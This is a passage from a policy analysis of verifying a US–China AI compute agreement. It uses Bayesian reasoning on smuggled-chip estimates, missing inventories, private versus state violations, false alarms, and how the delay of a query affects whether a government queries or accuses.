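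Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It guessed that the known cases covered between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handles, which gave about 700,000.

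Earlier estimates by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk are fairly close to Epoch AI's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent estimates would provide, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count sellers. An error in the CNAS work could therefore affect all three.

Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would be poor evidence of how often China would break a treaty. China never agreed to the American export rules, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. Many of the buyers are companies that want chips for their own business. A government that tolerates this trade might still keep a promise it made in return for something it wanted, and a government with no smuggling problem might cheat. The smuggling record is better evidence about the false alarm probability, because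 it shows how many chips can go missing without any secret government project.

Another way to estimate the prior is to start from the earlier prevalence estimate of 1.2% for nuclear safeguards. Multiplying it by 2.2 for states with substantial nuclear activities, and by two for the rivalry between the United States and China, gives about 5%. Both multipliers are borrowed or invented, so a prior of 1% or 15% would be just as easy to defend.

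### Whether a covert project would pay

Analysts can also estimate the prior from what a state would gain by cheating. Plan A's supplement on covert projects considers a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, to divert chips. It estimates that if the United States carries out its side of the plan competently, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare.

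The AI Futures Project thinks such a small share would rarely be worth the risk. In one branch of its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If governments believe this, few will cheat, and the prior should be low.

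Critics reply that cheating could still be worthwhile, because a new algorithm might need far less computing. One commenter on *AI 2040* argues that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. A hidden cluster that had been nearly useless would then become very valuable. Another commenter asks what would stop the American and Chinese governments from each running such an algorithm in secret if both knew how.

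Defenders of the plan answer that it deliberately slows research on algorithms, and that most past improvements depended on large amounts of computing. The evidence is mixed. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He also cites work showing that several of the most important innovations behave differently at large scale, so a secret laboratory might find promising ideas without knowing which would work.

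A small change in a government's view of this dispute could change whether it cheats. Suppose a state would lose 40 units if caught, monitors would catch it 30% of the time, and cheating undetected would gain it 1,000 units, but only if someone discovers a much more efficient algorithm. The state would then expect to gain by cheating if it puts the chance of that discovery above 1.7%. The prior probability of cheating would also depend on the monitoring, as in the inspection games, so any figure chosen before the treaty would need revising once monitoring began.

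The AI Futures Project's estimate is also about unambiguous evidence, a much higher standard than an alarm requires. A state might hide 1% of the world's chips without giving anyone proof and still leave gaps in inventories, odd purchases and rumours among engineers, each of which could justify a query.

### Missing chips

Suppose inspectors compare a country's purchase records with its data centres and find that a large number of chips are missing. Before the inspection, they put the probability of a covert project at 5%. They expect missing chips in 90% of cases where there is a covert project and, because of ordinary smuggling, in 60% of cases where there isn't. The table compares this with a world where ordinary losses appear in only 5% of cases without a covert project. It starts with 1,000 cases, of which 50 involve a covert project.

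| Chance of ordinary losses | Alarms with a covert project | Alarms without one | Probability of a project after an alarm | Probability if no chips are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 | 570 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 0.6% |

If smuggling is common, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability of a covert project from 5% to 7.3%, because inspectors would expect to find almost the same gap in the inventory of an innocent country. If smuggling is rare, the same gap has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability to about 50%.

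With the values from the earlier example, the government should query at both probabilities, 7.3% and 49%, under the three-way rule. But a neighbour or rival may think that missing a covert AI project would do far more harm than the 100 units assumed there. At 1,000 units, the rule calls for a query between 0.35% and 16%, so the government should still query at 7.3% but accuse at 49%. It should also query if no chips are missing, because the probability is then 0.6%, which is still above 0.35%.

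The size of the gap should affect the likelihood ratio. A few hundred missing chips are probably the work of a small trader, while a gap of 100,000 would take a larger operation. If such a gap appeared in half of the cases with a covert project and 5% of those without, it would raise the probability of a covert project from 5% to 34%. However, smugglers sometimes work on a large scale too. Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI uses, suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but had only about 86,000 in its data centres. Even in this case, Epoch AI doesn't treat smuggling as certain, and its model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

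Poor records also limit what inspectors can learn from a national total. Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so a covert project with 500,000 could fit within it. Inspectors would learn more by tracing individual chips. If they traced most of the missing chips to ordinary companies through a query, a covert project would be less likely, though they would have to see the chips and check them again later. Epoch AI describes a broker's $120 million order that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, and still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

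A treaty could make missing chips stronger evidence of cheating by reducing the number missing for other reasons. For example, it could let companies register smuggled chips without punishment during the first few months. Most companies that had bought them for ordinary business would have a reason to come forward, so the chips still missing afterwards would be more suspicious. The amnesty would work less well if companies feared that inspectors would give their names to American prosecutors.

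Small hidden sites create a similar problem. MIRI thinks an evader relying on them would need tens of thousands, with technicians visiting each one. If each of 20,000 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. But MIRI notes that the owner of a single site could deny any wrongdoing. If inspectors would also find an unregistered site in half of all innocent countries, finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Evidence connecting the site to others would be much stronger.

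Research bans are even harder to monitor, because many new ideas begin on small clusters, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. Whistleblowers could help, and Scher suggests rewards modelled on an American programme that has paid out over $2 billion for reports of financial crime. But rewards attract false reports too, and nobody knows how many there would be. Inspectors might also know exactly what a laboratory had done and still disagree about whether the ban covered it, as the two sides did over the Soviet Union's encrypted missile signals.

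### Breaches that a government did not order

A company might break an AI agreement for profit, and a group of researchers might break one because they disagree with it. Scher lists both as threats alongside secret government projects. So even if an alarm about a violation is probably true, it can be a poor reason to accuse the government.

Take 10,000 cases, each covering one country for a year. In 100 of them the government has ordered a violation, and in another 400 a private group has committed one. The alarm in the running example would sound as follows:

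| | Cases | Alarms | Share of alarms | Share if the government reported nothing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government violation | 100 | 95 | 17% | 33% |
| Private violation | 400 | 380 | 67% | 30% |
| No violation | 9,500 | 95 | 17% | 37% |

Five in six alarms are true, but only one in six comes from a government violation. A public accusation against the government would usually be wrong, even though the monitoring worked well.

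*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations they discover. They should normally notice a breach on their own territory or computers before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report it could suggest they were involved. The last column of the table assumes that governments would report 80% of private violations before the alarm, but only 10% of their own, perhaps to blame a company for them.

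Under these assumptions, a missing report doubles the probability that the government ordered a violation. It also more than doubles the probability that there was no violation, because then there would have been nothing to report. Inspectors should therefore first establish whether there was a violation, and only then ask why nobody reported it.

A government can also be responsible for a breach it didn't order, if the agreement requires it to police its own companies. Inspectors could then ask about a failure to enforce the rules, much as the 45 states questioned Russia in 2021 about Navalny's poisoning. A compliant government could respond by shutting the project down and letting inspectors check that it had. Refusing would be better evidence against it than the original alarm. This assumes that the government can control its companies. In Cankaya's worst case, the government and all its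 domestic companies cheat together, which would leave no one inside the country to report anything.

### When false alarms become routine

Frequent false alarms could lead inspectors to ignore true ones. Cankaya describes a related dilemma over technical mismatches, which could come from cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. The agreement will collapse if governments treat every bug as a violation, but if they get used to excusing anomalies as malfunctions, a cheat can use the same excuse.

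Inspectors who see many false alarms are right to lose some confidence in the system. Suppose its designers promised a false alarm probability of 1%, but the alarm sounds 50 times in 1,000 checks of sites known to be compliant. The false alarm probability is then about 5%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 95 to 19. At a prior of 1%, the PPV is 16% instead of 49%. Inspectors then have good reason to be slower to accuse, but a 16% chance of a violation is still well worth a query.

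It would be a mistake to stop investigating alarms. If inspectors follow up only one alarm in five, the chance that a violation leads to any response falls from 95% to 19%. In the earlier inspection game, an alarm that caught 20% of violations was too weak to deter the state from cheating. A state that noticed inspectors ignoring most alarms would also have a reason to encourage this, by causing harmless faults for several months before it began to cheat.

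Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to learn which innocent faults are common, and agreeing on a series of steps that ends with a finding of either error or malice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out possible steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to more intrusive checks. It adds that an investigation takes the operator's time and money, so an honest operator has a reason to avoid careless faults. For a state that keeps producing ambiguous violations, it suggests partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability.

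Penalties for ambiguous evidence will sometimes fall on innocent states, so they should be small and reversible, which makes extra inspections a better choice than sanctions. The monitoring body could also plant a few test faults to check that inspectors still respond, if the operator's government agreed in advance.

### The cost of a slow query

A query is useful only if the answer comes in time. Daley argues that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model. A state can dismantle a bomb factory after inspectors find it, but destroying one copy of a model leaves the others intact.

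Harack and colleagues explain why verification may be slow even if the technology is fast. An operator runs a computation, commits to a record of it, and lets inspectors check the record before governments can respond. Inspectors want short gaps between these steps, but the operator may want long ones because its data will be less sensitive after a few months.

The earlier model of responses can show how much delay matters. Suppose that each month spent waiting for an answer does 10 units of extra harm if there is a violation, with the other example costs unchanged:

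| Time until an answer | No action below | Query between | Accusation above | Response at 7.3% | Response at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.5% | 3.5% and 63% | 63% | Query | Query |
| 1 month | 4.0% | 4.0% and 54% | 54% | Query | Query |
| 5 months | 9.1% | 9.1% and 34% | 34% | No action | Accusation |
| 8 months | 28.6% | Never | 28.6% | No action | Accusation |

As queries take longer, the government has to decide on weaker evidence. It ignores some suspicions it would otherwise have checked and makes accusations it would otherwise have postponed. If a query takes eight months, about as long as the IAEA spent on North Korea between the first discrepancy and the Board's finding, it is never the best choice.

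Faster AI progress has the same effect as a longer wait. If progress doubled the harm to 20 units a month, a four-month query would be as useless as an eight-month one at 10 units a month. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, so a covert project might advance much further in a month than its human researchers could alone. The ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for answering a letter might still be acceptable, but months of argument about access would not be.

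Stopping the suspected activity during the investigation is one way to gain time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes temporary shutdowns of computing clusters among its emergency measures but warns of their high economic cost. Suppose that an investigation with a shutdown costs 10 instead of 2 but prevents all the harm from delay. The shutdown is then better than a five-month query if the probability of a violation is above 16%, and better than an accusation if the probability is below 49%.

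Shutting down machines would suit a mismatch at a declared data centre, where inspectors know which ones to turn off. It would do little about missing chips, because nobody can shut down a cluster they haven't found. Missing chips therefore need a quick response even though they are weaker evidence than a mismatch, and tracing them could take longer than repeating a computation. Governments could shorten the search by agreeing beforehand who may enter which buildings and how soon.

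### How much doubt to accept

Daley argues that technical evidence alone can't determine when verification is good enough. His example is the dispute in the test-ban talks over whether to allow seven or three inspections a year. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not calculations by seismologists. The treaty that the two countries signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

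Daley expects the same argument over AI, with an additional problem. Monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying can also reveal how quickly it could expand its computing or which sites do military work. The state fears spying and restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse. Daley thinks better AI analysis could speed up this cycle, because it would extract more secrets from the same data.

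Harack and colleagues give an example of a judgement that engineers can't make for politicians. Suppose a foolproof system covers 80% of a country's computing hardware. Whether the other 20% is a serious concern depends on what the agreement is for and how a cheat would behave. If the prior probability of a violation is 5% and a cheat would pick its hardware at random, getting no alarm lowers that probability to 1%. If the cheat knows which hardware the system doesn't cover, the probability stays at 5%.

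Governments decide how much remaining risk to accept, but analysts can calculate what each choice would require. In the missing-chips example with few ordinary losses, the probability of a covert project is still 0.6% after an inventory finds no gaps. A government that insists on 0.1% would need the detection probability to rise from 90% to about 98%. Engineers can estimate whether that is possible and what secrets the extra monitoring would expose, and negotiators can decide whether the improvement is worth it.

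Daley warns that some opponents of an agreement will present their objections as engineering requirements, and proposes that a panel both sides trust test possible methods of evasion against assumptions agreed in advance. A critic who claimed that a state could hide 100,000 chips would then have to show how, and the panel could estimate how often the monitoring would detect it. If the critic demanded a stricter standard after the system passed, everyone could see that the standard had changed.
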